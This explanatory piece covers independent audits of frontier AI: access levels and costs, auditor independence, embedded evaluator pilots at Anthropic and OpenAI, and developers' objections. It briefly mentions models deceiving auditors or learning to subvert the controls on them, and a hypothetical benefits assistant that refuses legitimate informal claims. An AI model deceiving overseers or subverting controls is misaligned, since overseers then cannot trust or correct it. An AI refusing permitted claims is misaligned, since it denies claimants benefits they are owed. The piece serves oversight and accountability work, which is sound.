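|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries, written reasoning, output probabilities | Any deliberate concealment; practice that departs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
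| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal access, parts of the training data, staff across several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' weights and activity, training data, internal messages on safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

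They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. In the benefits inspection, the matched pairs require little more than the first level. But to trace the cause, the auditor needs the labels and the model's internal activity, which companies would provide in full only at the third.

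### Who should inspect and who should pay

Few people could do this inspection alone, because it needs a statistician, a benefits lawyer, someone who understands how people write, and a researcher who can run experiments on a model's internal activity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. They cite research on financial auditing which found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results.

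The auditor also has to be independent, because the agency wants a finding that its decisions were sound and the charity wants to win. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's pay must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, since she may hope for more work from the same client. In other fields, auditors count as too dependent if one client supplies more than about 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and research into ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. For the benefits complaint, a regulator could choose the auditor and recover her fee from the agency.

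Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few auditors, because many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would inspect. Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not own such shares. A recent employee of an AI company could still do a narrow technical task under the lead auditor's supervision if the connection was disclosed.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, shows how quickly such conflicts arise. It picked Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. These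 ties don't prove that Faculty will be lenient, but a benefits claimant would have good reason to object to an auditor with similar ties to the agency.

### What embedded evaluators have been promised

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedding evaluators. Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An evaluator with that much access could examine the labels, the reward model and saved copies of the model together, which no outsider appears to have done publicly.

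In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment, including saved copies of models, source code and training data. The benefits auditor would want much the same resources.

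The individual agreements are more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, may request redactions, and decides on any further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

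Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more relevant to the question of feedback. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them. A similar question is whether training taught the benefits assistant to refuse informal claims. METR's investigators could not pursue that kind of question after the attack on Hugging Face. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Under such terms, a benefits auditor who heard from an engineer that raters had never seen the claim files would need the company's confirmation or another source before publishing that.

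Critics consider this a retreat from Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own description supports the point about limited access.

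### Developers' objections

Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of examining a whole company, and these prices would be far too high for a single complaint. The benefits auditor can work in stages, starting with the matched pairs, which need only 2,000 runs of a system the agency already operates. She can go on to the labels and white-box tests only if she finds a gap. Agencies that use the same underlying model could share the cost of inspecting it. Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to reduce costs, although they warn that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow.

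Security is a more serious objection, because anyone who copied the weights could use the model without its owner's safeguards. Casper and colleagues (2024) reply that auditors can run white-box tests without taking the weights away. A developer could give an auditor an interface for sending experiments and receiving results. It could also give her a mock model and dataset to prepare her tests on, then run them on the real ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing such an interface is an open problem, since some apparently harmless results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

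The alternative is a secure room at the developer's premises. There is precedent for this in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Protected hardware might eventually let the developer hide its model and the evaluator hide its tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested such a system, but only on small models that nobody was using in products.

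Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This could protect the company's methods, but it would conflict with Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that companies not be able to observe the tests. Another measure under discussion, preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once, would interfere less with the inspection.

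Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, after promising evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with control what they publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

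Redaction is a reasonable compromise for a public report but causes more trouble in a dispute. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that information a company regards as a trade secret may be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. If the developer removed the reward model's scores from the benefits report, the charity could read that style had affected refusals but could not check the explanation. The auditor could use a practice from company mergers, where a separate "clean team" examines secrets and stays out of decisions where knowing them would create a conflict. A tribunal could also see the full report in private.

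Google made a different objection while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. For the charity's main complaint, Google is largely right, because 1,000 matched pairs show the effect of style better than the code could. But the pairs can't show whether the raters, the starting model or a faulty income reader caused the refusals, which the agency needs to know to decide what to repair.
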